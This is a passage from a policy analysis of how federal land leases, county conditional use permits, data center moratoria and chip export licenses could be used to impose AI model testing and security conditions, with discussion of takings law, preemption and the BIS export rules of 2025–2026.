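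The Biden order demanded federal access, which bidders may now choose to offer. McDonald, Greenberg and colleagues (2025) note in *DOE Opportunity to Lease INL Land for AI Data Centers* that applicants in Idaho may discuss providing the department with computing resources. Oak Ridge's goals also include supporting the national laboratory's own AI work. A bidder might volunteer strong security to stand out, but this may do little to help its bid at Oak Ridge, where the department gives most weight to its own financial return and the bidder's finances.

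Negotiators still have room to add terms to a federal lease for a data center at Savannah River. In July 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, chose the contractor Amentum to negotiate the lease. The plan is for a 1-gigawatt data center and about 2 gigawatts of generation, starting with natural gas and moving to nuclear power. The selection is not a final award, and any agreement depends on safety and security evaluations and other approvals (NNSA, 2026). The announcement names no AI company that will use the data center. A lease condition requiring model testing would therefore have to be a promise by Amentum about tenants it may not have found yet.

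### How a conditional use permit works

Most data centers stand on private land, which local governments regulate mainly through zoning. A zoning code divides land into districts and lists what owners may build in each. Some uses are allowed "by right," so officials must approve any project that meets the published standards. Others need a conditional use permit, sometimes called a special use permit or special exception. For these, the local government accepts that the use may suit the district, but it reviews each project and can attach conditions. A county that allows data centers by right gives up most of its ability to negotiate over individual projects.

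The applicant submits plans and studies, officials review them, and the planning commission or elected board holds a public hearing. The commission or board then rejects the project or approves it, with or without conditions. After construction, inspectors and neighbors watch for violations. Before a local government revokes a permit, it normally has to give notice, let the owner respond and show that the owner broke a condition.

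The *Data Center Ordinance* (2026) of Mercer County, North Dakota, requires a data center to get a conditional use permit in the industrial district, then a development permit confirming that the construction plans match the first permit. The text is dated June 24, 2026, and contains blanks for cross-references, so it may be a draft. The applicant must submit a noise study, figures for average and peak daily water use, a description of the cooling technology and evidence of enough electrical capacity. The building must be at least half a mile from the nearest home, school, church or public park, measured from the source of the noise, and farther if the noise limits require it.

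The county would monitor the data center through an annual report on construction phases and expansion plans. An expansion requires an amended permit, which gives the county another chance to set conditions. The county can fine an owner who breaks the rules or order the owner to fix the problem, and it can suspend operations if the owner ignores the order. If the data center stands unused for 12 months and nobody submits a plan to restart it, the owner must pay to restore the site.

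None of these provisions concerns the AI models inside the data centers. Activists who want much tougher permits also concentrate on physical effects. The AI Now Institute's *North Star Data Center Policy Toolkit* (2026), written largely to help communities stop or restrict data centers, has local chapters on noise, water, energy, air pollution, labor and tax breaks. It covers the harms of AI systems in a separate chapter from conditional use permits. A county engineer can measure noise at a property line, and the neighbors who hear it can vote in local elections, while the people a stolen or dangerous model might hurt could live anywhere.

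Suspending operations would also be too broad a response to a problem with one tenant's model. If a tenant skipped a required test, closing the building would cut off every other tenant and their customers. A county board would hesitate to do that, and the tenant would know it. A condition on training needs a penalty aimed at the company responsible, such as requiring the building's owner to end that company's access.

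### Permits for buildings without a known tenant

Mercer County requires the names of the owner, the applicant and several design professionals. It does not ask who will use the computers, and many applicants could not say. A property developer may seek approval years before opening and look for tenants in the meantime. Tenants also change, and a cloud provider's customers can change by the hour. Even when a developer has a customer, the public may not learn its name, because companies often keep their expansion plans confidential. AI Now Institute calls Amazon Web Services' Project Blue in Tucson, Arizona, a secretive proposal. Public anger there led the city to draft rules for large water users, and the developer continued with the project even after the city council rejected it.

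A county therefore has to write its condition around a future event. Hypothetical wording might be:

> Before any company begins a training run above 10²⁶ FLOP at this site, the owner shall give the county the company's name and a certificate from a federal agency that the company's security and testing plans meet current federal standards. The owner shall include this duty in every lease and require tenants to include it in their own contracts.

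The owner knows about the duty when applying, and any tenant learns of it before signing. The county only has to check that a certificate exists, not read a security plan. Mercer County already handles electricity this way. An applicant that buys power from a utility can submit a certificate from a utility officer, and the county must accept it as conclusive evidence that service is adequate and that rates are structured to recover the costs. The ordinance also states that the county has no authority over the rates.

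Utilities routinely deal with large customers and can certify their service, but a county cannot require a federal agency to certify a data center tenant's plans. If the agency declined, the condition would become a ban on frontier training at the site. The county would also struggle to detect a tenant that trained without telling the owner, because power and water records show how heavily a building is used but not which model is being trained there.

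Permits usually pass to later owners along with the land, so a condition on AI training could still apply after the building is sold. It would no longer apply to a model whose training moved to another county.

### Moratoria and the Sanders bill

Some opponents of data centers want to stop construction until new laws are in place. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a national halt in March 2026 in the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*. The bill covers any site used to develop or run AI models "at scale," which it does not define. It also covers sites above 20 megawatts that can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack or that cool individual components with liquid. An inspector could apply these physical tests without knowing the building's tenant, but the tests would also cover some data centers that do other kinds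 of heavy computing.

Companies could not start building or upgrading such sites, or continue work already under way. The moratorium would last until Congress passed one or more laws that met a list of demands and expressly ended it. One demand is that the federal government review and approve AI products before release to ensure that they are safe and effective. Others concern job losses and sharing AI's wealth with the public. Future data centers could not raise electricity bills, harm the environment or receive government subsidies, and they would have to create union jobs. Affected communities would gain the power to reject them.

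The bill would also require the Energy Secretary to publish quarterly reports on every AI data center. The reports would cover water, energy, emissions, noise, wages and financing, but not who trains models there or how much compute they use. The Secretary could issue subpoenas, inspect sites and make future permits depend on compliance. Although model safety is among the bill's main aims, inspectors would examine the facilities rather than the models trained in them.

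The export clause would require the Commerce Secretary to prohibit exports of computing hardware for AI data centers, or for training or deploying models at scale, to any country without laws comparable to those the bill requires in the United States. The ban would also cover reexports and transfers within such a country. The clause has no performance threshold like TPP, and it covers ordinary semiconductors, networking equipment and storage as well as AI chips. It would take effect on the day of enactment, when few if any countries would have comparable laws, so it would begin as a near-total ban on selling hardware for AI use overseas. A foreign buyer could not qualify by accepting strict security terms, because eligibility would depend on its country's laws.

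Unlike a moratorium, which puts pressure on legislators, a condition puts pressure on the company that wants to build. A developer that accepts the required tests gets its permit, and one that refuses doesn't. Under a moratorium, careful and careless developers both wait, so a developer gains nothing by improving its security. Existing data centers also keep running, so companies that already have plenty of compute can go on training while newcomers wait. But a moratorium is much easier to enforce, because checking whether construction has stopped doesn't require understanding a model.

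State and local campaigns began well before the Sanders bill. In Indiana, the Citizens Action Coalition called for a statewide moratorium in October 2024. By December 2025, opposition had led officials to reject or developers to withdraw at least 13 data centers in the state, according to the AI Now Institute. The institute recommends temporary local pauses, statewide or regional moratoria, and a federal halt until public protections are in place. It also worries that restrictions in one town may push construction into the next, which is an argument for acting at the state level or above.

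Landowners may challenge a long pause as a taking of their property. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the Supreme Court held that moratoria totaling 32 months did not automatically require compensation, and told courts to weigh the circumstances, including the length of the delay. A local pause of six months or a year while officials write new rules is therefore fairly safe. The Sanders moratorium has no end date, which would make it easier to challenge.

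### Constitutional limits on permit conditions

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. A permitting office could get around that rule by withholding building permits until owners gave up some land. The Supreme Court created two tests to prevent this.

In *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987), a couple wanted to replace a beach bungalow with a larger house. The commission said the house would block the public's view of the ocean, and would allow it only if the couple let people walk across their beachfront. The Court found no "essential nexus," or real connection, between the harm and the demand, because a path along the sand would not help people on the road see the water. A limit on the house's height would have had that connection, since it would have helped preserve the view.

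*Dolan v. City of Tigard* (1994) added a limit on how much a government can demand in exchange for a permit. A shop owner in Oregon wanted a bigger store and a paved parking lot, and the city asked for land for flood control and a bicycle path. The Court accepted that paving worsens floods and that a larger store attracts traffic. But it required "rough proportionality" between a project's effects and what the government takes, and the city had not shown how much traffic the path would offset.

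The Court applied both tests to demands for money in *Koontz* (2013). In *Sheetz v. County of El Dorado* (2024), which concerned a $23,420 traffic fee for a single home, it held that the tests apply to conditions set by legislation, such as a county ordinance, as well as those set by permitting officials. The Court did not decide how precisely a fee schedule for a whole class of projects must match the effects of each project.

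If a new water main costs $10 million and a data center will use 30% of its capacity, the county can defend a charge of about $3 million, but it would have trouble defending the full $10 million unless nobody else needed the pipe. If the county instead demanded $10 million for research on AI safety, it would probably lose, because the money would address harm that the building's tenants might cause far away, and nobody can estimate how much the research would reduce that harm.

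A duty to test models or protect weights is harder to classify, because the county isn't asking for land or money. The Court has generally confined *Nollan* and *Dolan* to demands for property, so they might not apply to a testing requirement. They might apply to an order to hand over the results, because the Court treated trade secrets as property in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), and reports on a frontier model can reveal how a company built it. Requiring a certificate that the tenant passed an outside review would carry less legal risk than requiring a copy of the report.

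Development agreements, which are contracts between a county and a developer, often contain promises that the zoning code could not impose. But Mercer County requires a developer to sign one to get a permit, so even after signing, the developer may argue that the county forced it to give up property.

### Local authority, expertise and federal preemption

Even a condition that takes no property needs a legal basis. Counties and cities have only the powers that their states give them, and zoning powers generally concern how people use land, not who they are or what they produce. A county can require fences, guards and an emergency plan because an intruder could endanger people nearby. It would have more difficulty justifying, as a land-use matter, a condition on whether a model can help someone make a weapon. A state legislature could remove the doubt by giving counties the power to impose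 such conditions, but it might prefer to regulate developers itself, as several states have done.

Lack of expertise is a smaller obstacle than it appears. Mercer County does not employ specialists in archaeology or endangered species, so it sends applicants to the state historic preservation office and the US Fish & Wildlife Service, whose staff already do this work. A county that wanted to test models would have to find an evaluator, judge whether its tests were good and obtain the tenant's cooperation, all for perhaps one building. If many counties did this separately, they would set different standards, and developers would choose the easiest.

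Federal law can also preempt, or override, local conditions. This can happen when a federal statute expressly overrides them, when they conflict with federal law, or when Congress has left no room for local rules in the field. Nuclear power is a close comparison. In *Pacific Gas & Electric* (1983), the Supreme Court upheld California's moratorium on new nuclear plants because the state had acted for economic reasons. The Court also said that the federal government had occupied the field of nuclear safety, so a moratorium based on safety concerns would have failed. If Congress gave one federal agency control over frontier AI safety, courts would probably strike down a county's limits on dangerous models but uphold its limits on water and noise.

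In December 2025 President Trump ordered officials to draft a law overriding state AI rules, but told them to exempt state laws on data center infrastructure, other than generally applicable permitting reforms. It is unclear whether this exemption would cover a testing condition in a building permit, which a county would call an infrastructure rule but a developer would call an AI law presented as one.

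### Why a landlord can ask for more

*Nollan* and *Dolan* protect people who already own land and want to use it, and a company bidding for a federal site doesn't own it yet. The government can keep the land or offer it on terms, and a bidder who dislikes the terms can build elsewhere. The government therefore doesn't have to show that a testing requirement is proportionate to the building's effects on the neighborhood. Local zoning doesn't apply to federal property either, as the Department of Energy points out to bidders at Oak Ridge.

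States and cities gain some of this freedom when they lease their own land. In *Boston Harbor* (1993), the Supreme Court allowed a Massachusetts agency to require a labor agreement on a construction project it was paying for, as a private buyer might, although federal law would have barred the state from regulating labor relations in that way. But in *Gould* (1986), the Court had stopped Wisconsin from refusing to buy from companies that repeatedly broke federal labor law, because the state was punishing conduct unrelated to its purchases. By this reasoning, a city that leases land for a data center has a stronger legal position if it requires secure handling of models at that site than if it sets conditions on all of the tenant's operations.

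Flow-down clauses raise a related problem for states. Alaska once sold timber from state land on condition that buyers process it in Alaska before shipping it out. In *South-Central Timber* (1984), four justices concluded that the state could choose its terms as a seller of timber but could not use them to control the separate business of processing it. A subtenant might make the same argument against a condition in a state lease, particularly if the condition favored local companies. The federal government doesn't face that limit, which comes from the Constitution's protection of trade between states.

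Federal agencies that lease out land face other legal limits on the conditions they set. The Energy Department leases land under the Atomic Energy Act and related statutes, and the Defense Department under a law on military property, so their lease terms have to fit the purposes of those laws. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society*, a 2013 case about health grants, the Supreme Court held that the government could not use funding to control a recipient's speech outside the program it paid for. Executive Order 14141 mostly followed the spirit of that rule by tying its evaluation term to models that companies developed, ran or stored at the site, or used in work performed there.

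The tighter limit on lease conditions is how much the leases are worth to developers. Hogan Lovells' *DOE opens the door to AI data centers and energy projects* explains that the Energy Department will not give lessees in Idaho access to its own power lines, water rights or fiber connections. They get the land and a promise of quick environmental review, and have to arrange the rest themselves. IFP's proposed trade relied on getting developers electricity sooner. In return for land alone, developers would probably accept only modest security and testing terms.

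## Conditions in chip export licenses

BIS can ask for more in an export license than the Energy Department can in a federal lease. A developer that finds a lease too demanding can build on private land, but a foreign data center that needs Nvidia's or AMD's best chips has few other sellers to turn to. So far, BIS's requirements have mainly concerned who will use the chips and how the buyer will guard them.

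### From application to expiry

The exporter applies online, naming the chips, the buyer, any intermediaries and the intended use. In *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security estimates the average time for an application at 29.7 minutes. Collecting evidence from a foreign data center takes much longer.

Several agencies then review the request. Under a 1995 executive order, BIS has nine days to send an application to the Defense, Energy and State Departments, which have 30 days to make a recommendation. If they disagree, an interagency committee considers the case, and a department that still objects can appeal, ultimately to the president. The order allows 90 days in all, though difficult cases can take longer. This process often leads to conditions, because a department that would otherwise oppose a sale may accept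 it with extra terms.

The license lists the goods, the quantity, the parties and the conditions. The exporter files a customs record for each shipment and keeps its paperwork for five years. Conditions can add duties, such as confirming delivery or reporting where the chips are. US officials may visit the buyer before BIS decides (a pre-license check) or afterward to see whether the chips are where they should be.

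A license generally lasts four years. An exporter with chips still to ship must then get an extension or apply again, which gives BIS a chance to change the terms. Even after the license expires, the buyer may need a separate license to resell the chips it already has.

### Whom a condition binds, and under what law

The exporter holds the license and is responsible for meeting its conditions, except those that BIS directs at another party. The exporter must send those conditions in writing to the companies they apply to, and BIS can require a signed acknowledgment. A foreign cloud provider that then breaks a condition can itself violate US law, because the EAR continue to apply to the chips abroad.

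The tenant never takes possession of a chip, so a license condition usually binds the tenant only through a flow-down clause, which passes the condition on by contract. The law firm Kelley Drye (2025) explains that different firms may own a data center, guard it and run its cybersecurity. A license therefore needs to name the company responsible for each security duty. If it only requires "the data center" to be secure, each firm could blame the others for a failure.

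The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives BIS authority to regulate exports, reexports and in-country transfers, require licenses for them, and take other necessary steps that the law doesn't prohibit. One of the act's aims is to restrict exports that would add significantly to another country's military potential in ways that harm US security.

A duty to test whether a model can help design a weapon or attack a power grid would fit that aim fairly well, unlike a duty to test whether it gives fair answers to job applicants. BIS could also justify a condition on models trained with the licensed chips more easily than one on everything the buyer develops. No court has settled how far such a condition could go, and few may get to rule on it, because the act exempts BIS from the usual requirement to invite public comment and from the usual route for challenging an agency in court. A county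 that attached the same duty to a building permit would be far easier to sue.

### Why most terms stay secret

License applications reveal prices, customers and planned purchases, which competitors would like to see. The act therefore keeps the applications confidential, with an exception for congressional committees.

In November 2026 a committee chairman used that exception to publish records on chips for China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) describes the release as the most detailed in the act's history. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips, and BIS had approved 879,868, about a quarter. The approvals ran from December 2025 through May 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), and the entries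 are labeled "Approved, not shipped." The records therefore don't confirm that any of these chips arrived.

A disclosure like this depends on a committee taking an interest in a particular country. People outside government have no regular way to find out whether a license for Malaysia or Kazakhstan requires model testing. BIS could already have imposed such a requirement privately.

### The data center validated end user program

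An ordinary license covers particular shipments from a particular exporter. A validated end user, or VEU, gets approval in advance, and exporters can then send it eligible goods without a license for each shipment. The program originally served companies in China and India, many of them in chipmaking. In October 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security opened it to data centers in any country to which exports of advanced chips needed a license, except countries in Country Group D:5. The bureau expected ten applications.

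An applicant had to list its current and potential customers, unless the law prohibited this or the circumstances were exceptional. It had to disclose business ties to governments, armed forces and companies on US restricted lists. It also had to describe the physical security of each site, employees' access, the network's design, its plans for logging activity and reporting incidents, and how it would keep Chinese equipment out. A cloud provider had to explain how it verified tenants' identities and controlled their access. A further document, the technology control plan, had to state how much compute each type of use required.

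The applicant's government also had to contact the Commerce and State Departments and give assurances that the technology would be safe and secure in its country. The rule didn't specify the wording of these assurances, so their strength would depend on negotiation. US officials would also consider the country's own export controls, since a government that doesn't enforce such controls can do little to stop a company from re-exporting chips.

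If the four reviewing agencies agreed, BIS would send an approval letter with conditions suited to the risk. The rule's examples include security measures, inspections by US officials, a ban on access by people working for certain entities, and a limit on computing power for customers of concern. Every six months, the data center would report its chip inventory, its customers, and how each customer was using the compute. It could use the chips only at its own approved sites.

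None of the published terms govern how a model is trained or tested. BIS would have learned from the reports that a customer was training a model, but not what data it used or whether anyone had checked the model for dangerous capabilities. Because BIS set conditions case by case, it could have added a testing duty to an approval letter without rewriting the rule, though no example in the rule suggests such a duty.

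If BIS stopped requiring a license to send a certain chip to the data center's location, the conditions tied to that chip would also end, even while the chip was still in use. This makes sense for a rule about hardware, since old chips become common and less sensitive, but it would work badly for a duty about models, because training a dangerous model on older chips doesn't make it safer.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

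Three months later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, required a license to send advanced chips to any country, with some exceptions. Companies based in the United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Japan and Germany, could generally buy chips for use in those countries without a license if they certified that they would follow certain terms. The strict controls on Group D:5 and Macau remained. Everyone else faced limits on quantity, which were higher for companies that accepted security duties.

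BIS set the limits in TPP. The last column below shows how long a buyer would take to reach 10²⁶ FLOP if it put its full allowance into one cluster and ran the cluster at 40% of peak speed with 16-bit arithmetic.

| Limit for countries in the middle group | Total TPP | Roughly equal to | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small-order exception, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 H100 chips | 4.7 years |
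| Ordinary licenses, per country, 2025–2027 | 790 million | 50,000 H100 chips | 2 months |
| National VEU, per company per country, by the end of 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 H100 chips | 9 days |

The small-order exception let universities and ordinary businesses buy chips without giving them enough for frontier training. BIS intended the country limit to allow models "short of the frontier," but a country that gathered its whole allocation in one place could have passed 10²⁶ FLOP in a couple of months. The plan relied on buyers splitting the chips among themselves and on the frontier moving well beyond 10²⁶ FLOP by 2027.

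Validated end users (VEUs) got the largest allowances. National VEUs received approval for one country at a time. Universal VEUs, which had to be based in the United States or one of the 18 allies, could build data centers in most of the world with a single approval. They had to keep at least 75% of their advanced chips within that group of countries and no more than 7% in any one country outside it. Both kinds had to meet the requirements of a detailed security annex, which drew its cybersecurity requirements from FedRAMP High, the US government's standard for cloud systems that hold its most sensitive unclassified data. BIS gave companies until January 2026 to comply with three of the annex's paragraphs, eight months longer than for most of the rule.

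The rule's export control on unpublished model weights covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP, and BIS wanted companies to store those weights abroad only under strict security. Developers that published their weights needed no license, because BIS followed its normal practice of exempting published material. The control therefore did not stop a developer from posting its model online for anyone to download, even though copying the same model to a guarded data center in Brazil could face heavy restrictions.

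The rule came closest to a training condition in the certification for allied buyers. A cloud provider had to promise to get BIS's agreement before renting a company from outside the allied group enough compute to train a model above the weights threshold. That term restricted who could train a very large model and where, but it didn't require eligible companies to use particular safeguards during training or run particular tests before release.

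BIS never enforced these requirements. Companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply with most of the rule, but on May 13 the agency announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officers not to enforce it. The announcement did not change the written regulations. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later found that the instruction not to enforce was a rule under the Congressional Review Act. That act requires agencies to send their rules to Congress, and BIS had not sent this one.

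A replacement rule reached the White House for review in February 2026, but BIS withdrew it on March 13 (Chemical Facility Security News, *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule*, 2026). The old text was still in the Code of Federal Regulations in mid-2026, when the law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026) reviewed the controls. BIS formally rescinded the old rule in November 2026, though Morrison Foerster notes that it kept a few pieces, including a license exception for chip manufacturing. For 18 months, data centers planning their security had to work from regulations that BIS had promised not to enforce. Companies that spent money to comply early gained nothing, which may make others slower to prepare for the next rule.

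### The January 2026 rule for H200-class chips

The rule for China is narrower and concerns chips that companies want to ship. To qualify for case-by-case review by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Memory bandwidth is the speed at which a chip reads and writes stored data, and it often limits how fast a large model can produce answers. Nvidia's H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, and AMD's MI325X is just under the limit at about 20,900. Nvidia's newer B200 exceeds it, at about 36,000. The easier review applies only to exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. If a Chinese company wants the same chips for a data center in another country, BIS still presumes that it will refuse the license.

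Several certifications protect American buyers. The exporter must show that the sale won't delay US orders or divert factory capacity from chips for US customers. Sales to China are capped at half of US sales, counting every unit of the product sold in the United States since its launch there. A chip that has sold well in the United States for two years therefore starts with a large allowance for China, even if American customers have moved on to faster chips.

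Before each shipment is exported, an independent laboratory must confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the license describes. The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States, do the testing there and have no financial stake in the sale. It checks processing performance, memory and the speed of connections to other chips, and it can test a sample of its own choosing instead of every chip. The tests are good evidence of a chip's performance because its peak speed doesn't depend on who owns it, but the laboratory learns nothing about the models that the buyer will train.

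BIS relies much more on the buyer's word about how the chips are used. The exporter must describe the buyer's physical security and customer checks, but the rule sets no minimum standard for either. The exporter must also list intended remote users from China, Macau, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Belarus, Cuba and Venezuela. The rule has no schedule for updating that list, whereas a data center VEU had to report its customers every six months. BIS says it will routinely confirm the certifications by any method it considers appropriate, which leaves open what it can confirm inside a Chinese data center.

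The exporter must also certify that no military user will receive the chips or have remote access to them. The EAR's definition of a military user serves a different purpose from the Defense Department's list of alleged Chinese military companies, so a company can be on the list without failing the license test. BIS authorized 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which appear on the 2026 list, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). The Defense Department added some approved buyers to the list only after BIS had cleared their licenses.

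Two license terms concern models. If the buyer rents out computing power, neither it nor its cloud customers may transfer weights trained on the chips to a user not disclosed in the license, unless BIS authorizes it. They also may not give a prohibited military or weapons-related user remote access to an algorithm trained on the chips. Alibaba and other Chinese companies often publish their weights for anyone to download. Read literally, the first term could prohibit that for a model trained on licensed chips, since nobody can disclose every future downloader in advance. The rule doesn't mention open release, and BIS would find such a ban hard to enforce because weights don't show which chips they were trained on.

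These terms govern who receives a finished model, but the rule doesn't regulate how the buyer trains it or require anyone to test it. The chip quantities are large enough for frontier training. If all of Tencent's 150,000 chips were H200s in one cluster, they could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about three weeks at 40% of peak speed. Under the published rule, Tencent could do that without notifying BIS of the run or giving it any test results. The approvals may contain private conditions that require either, but the administration has announced none.

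### Penalties and inspections

A company that breaks a license condition can face criminal or civil penalties. A willful violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. The maximum civil penalty for each violation is the greater of $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, so the penalty on a $2 billion chip order could reach $4 billion. BIS can also bar a company from receiving US exports or add it to the Entity List, which imposes license requirements on named foreign organizations.

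Some penalties for violating export controls have been large. Seagate agreed in 2023 to pay $300 million for selling more than seven million hard drives to Huawei without the required licenses. Cadence, which makes chip design software, pleaded guilty in 2025 over sales to a Chinese military university and agreed to pay more than $140 million in combined penalties. In February 2026, Applied Materials settled for about $252 million over chipmaking equipment that reached the Chinese manufacturer SMIC through South Korea. That was roughly the maximum penalty, which is twice the value of the equipment.

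These penalties are big enough to worry an exporter, but all three cases involved goods that went to the wrong buyer. Such a sale leaves evidence, including invoices, shipping records and a named customer, and there is much less of it when a cloud provider lets a tenant skip a safety test. The cases also took years. Seagate's sales ended in 2021 and Applied Materials' in 2022, and a developer could train and replace several generations of models in the time BIS needed to finish either case.

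BIS has few people to look for violations abroad. In 2024 it had about a dozen export control officers posted overseas, one of whom covered both Southeast Asia and Australia. With help from other US staff, the agency has recently carried out more than 1,000 checks a year, but those cover everything it regulates, from aircraft parts to chemicals. Chips usually come eight to a server, so the chips approved for China alone would fill about 110,000 servers. An officer could count a sample and compare serial numbers in a day or two. To find out what the servers had been used to train, the officer would need the tenant's cooperation, logs and the skills to interpret them.

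Inspectors also need permission to enter. In China, the Commerce Ministry arranges the visits and can delay them. BIS responded in 2022 with a policy that puts a company on a warning list if its government blocks a check for 60 days, and starts the process of moving it to the Entity List after another 60 days. The policy gives both the company and its government a reason to cooperate, but four months is more than enough time to move chips or delete records.

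Revoking a license is much faster than bringing a case, because BIS can revise, suspend or revoke a license without notice and without first proving a crime. Revocation stops only shipments that haven't left, so in a large order it becomes a weaker response as more of the chips are delivered. After the last delivery, BIS's main threat is to refuse the next license.

### What leverage remains after delivery

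Critics of relying on license conditions point out that an installed chip keeps working even if its owner violates them. The US government can't easily repossess hardware in another country, and it has no way to stop ordinary AI chips from starting up. A buyer could therefore accept every condition and break some of them once the chips arrive. The temptation is greatest with training, because the buyer needs the chips for only a few months to produce a model that it can keep indefinitely.

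Others reply that data centers are never finished customers. They need replacement parts, software support and, above all, newer chips.

Cutting off spare parts would give a government little leverage over an operator that already has its chips. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100 chips, it recorded 148 interruptions from faulty processors in 54 days. Even if every fault had destroyed a chip, which is unlikely, Meta would have lost about 6% of them in a year. An operator that lost chips at that rate and couldn't replace them would still have more than four-fifths after three years, and it could also take parts from idle machines. Losing software support would hurt more gradually, as bugs went unfixed and new models ran less efficiently, but much of the software is easy to download.

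Buyers' need for new chips gives BIS more leverage over them. A B200 has more than twice the TPP of an H200, so a cloud provider stuck with old hardware would soon struggle to match competitors' prices. For a company like Microsoft, which buys chips every year for sites in many countries, breaking a condition at one data center would put a worldwide business at risk. Companies that plan to expand for years, such as G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, also have a lot to lose. The threat of losing future licenses would have little effect on a shell company set up to make one purchase. It is also weaker in China, where the government wants companies to move to domestic chips, because a buyer that expects to switch to Huawei will care less about its next American license.

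The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has acted as though its power lies in future purchases. In November 2026 it told data centers that already supplied large amounts of compute to companies from Group D:5 or Macau that they had 90 days to get a license or "face future export restrictions." A year earlier it had withdrawn validated end user (VEU) status from foreign-owned chip factories in China, which McPherson (2025) called a significant sweep in *BIS Ending Validated End User (VEU) Program*. Those factories depend on a steady flow of American parts, so BIS could have brought them close to a halt. Instead, it said it would license the exports they needed to keep operating, but not those they needed to expand or upgrade. The owners included Samsung and SK Hynix, which are from an allied country and make memory chips the world needed.

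A threat to refuse the next license also works only if the government is willing to carry it out. Refusal costs the American seller revenue and may damage a diplomatic relationship unrelated to the violation. Officials will find it easier to hold back a few thousand chips than to cancel a multibillion-dollar project. BIS could therefore make its conditions more effective by approving large orders in batches and releasing each batch only after the buyer has supplied the evidence due for the previous one. For a condition on training, that evidence would have to arrive before BIS releases the batch that completes the cluster, because a buyer with enough chips for a frontier run can finish the model while BIS is still deciding how to respond.

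## The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips

Until late 2026, a Chinese company that couldn't get a license to buy an advanced American chip could usually rent one instead. It would open an account with a data center in Malaysia or Japan, upload its code and download the trained model. The chips never moved, so nobody applied for a license and BIS had no chance to set conditions. On November 19, 2026, a new section of the EAR, § 744.24, took effect and closed much of this gap. A data center abroad now generally needs a license to give companies based in China or certain other countries remote access to more than a fixed amount of computing power.

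### Why renting a chip did not count as an export

Exporting an item generally means sending it out of the country, but a company that rents computing time receives only the results. In *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the law firm Wiley traces the policy to January 2009, when BIS advised that supplying computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the EAR. BIS repeated this in 2014. It also took the view that a company could let people abroad use a program on its US server without exporting the program, as long as they couldn't download it or obtain its code.

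BIS gave this advice years before it first restricted AI chips in 2022. From November 2023, as Crowell & Moring explains, a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary needed a license to buy an advanced AI server, but it could rent an identical one from a nearby data center without a license. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* describes cloud access as "a path of least resistance" for companies that can't get the hardware. Some suppliers, such as Singapore's Megaspeed, built a business on providing this access.

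BIS first tried to narrow the gap by interpreting its existing rules. On May 13, 2025, the day it announced that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule, it published a policy statement warning chip suppliers about AI training. Suppliers might need a license if they knew a foreign cloud provider would use their chips to train models for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction, on behalf of parties based in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country such as China. A provider that switched chips it already owned to such work might also need a license, as might Americans who helped with it.

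This guidance was hard to apply because it depended on what the customer was training. A cloud provider rarely knows how people will eventually use a model, and a Chinese developer training a general-purpose chatbot has no reason to mention military users, even if it later finds some. The guidance did not restrict ordinary commercial training unless the supplier knew of a military or weapons purpose.

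Congress considered giving BIS clearer authority. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act on January 12, 2026. The bill would let BIS regulate foreigners' use of controlled items through the internet or the cloud (Latham & Watkins, *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, 2026). After the House vote, it still needed the Senate's approval and the president's signature (Wise, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries’ Remote Access*, 2026). Two senators from each party backed the Senate version. If the bill hasn't passed both chambers when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, it lapses and must be reintroduced.

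BIS instead issued its 132-page rule under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 without first inviting public comment, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026).

### When § 744.24 requires a license

Section 744.24 is an end-use control, which regulates a chip according to how it will be used. A company needs a license to export, reexport or transfer an advanced chip if it knows that the chip will go into a data center that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in Group D:5 or Macau. The control also covers servers containing such chips, and related software and technology. BIS did not declare that renting out a chip is itself an export, and Wiley concludes that the rule narrows the old position on cloud services without entirely overturning it.

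Under the EAR, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it when a company deliberately avoids finding out. A server maker that sells thousands of chips to a data center known for renting to developers in Shenzhen couldn't protect itself by not asking about the data center's customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security expects exporters, data centers and foreign foundries to investigate who owns or controls their customers, directly or indirectly.

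A customer's nationality depends on where it and its ultimate parent, the company at the top of its ownership chain, are headquartered. A subsidiary in Singapore counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is in Hangzhou. A startup that moves its headquarters from Beijing to Singapore and has no parent in China appears not to count as Chinese, even if the same engineers continue the same work. The control also covers indirect access, so a data center can't avoid it by renting to a middleman whose customer is Chinese.

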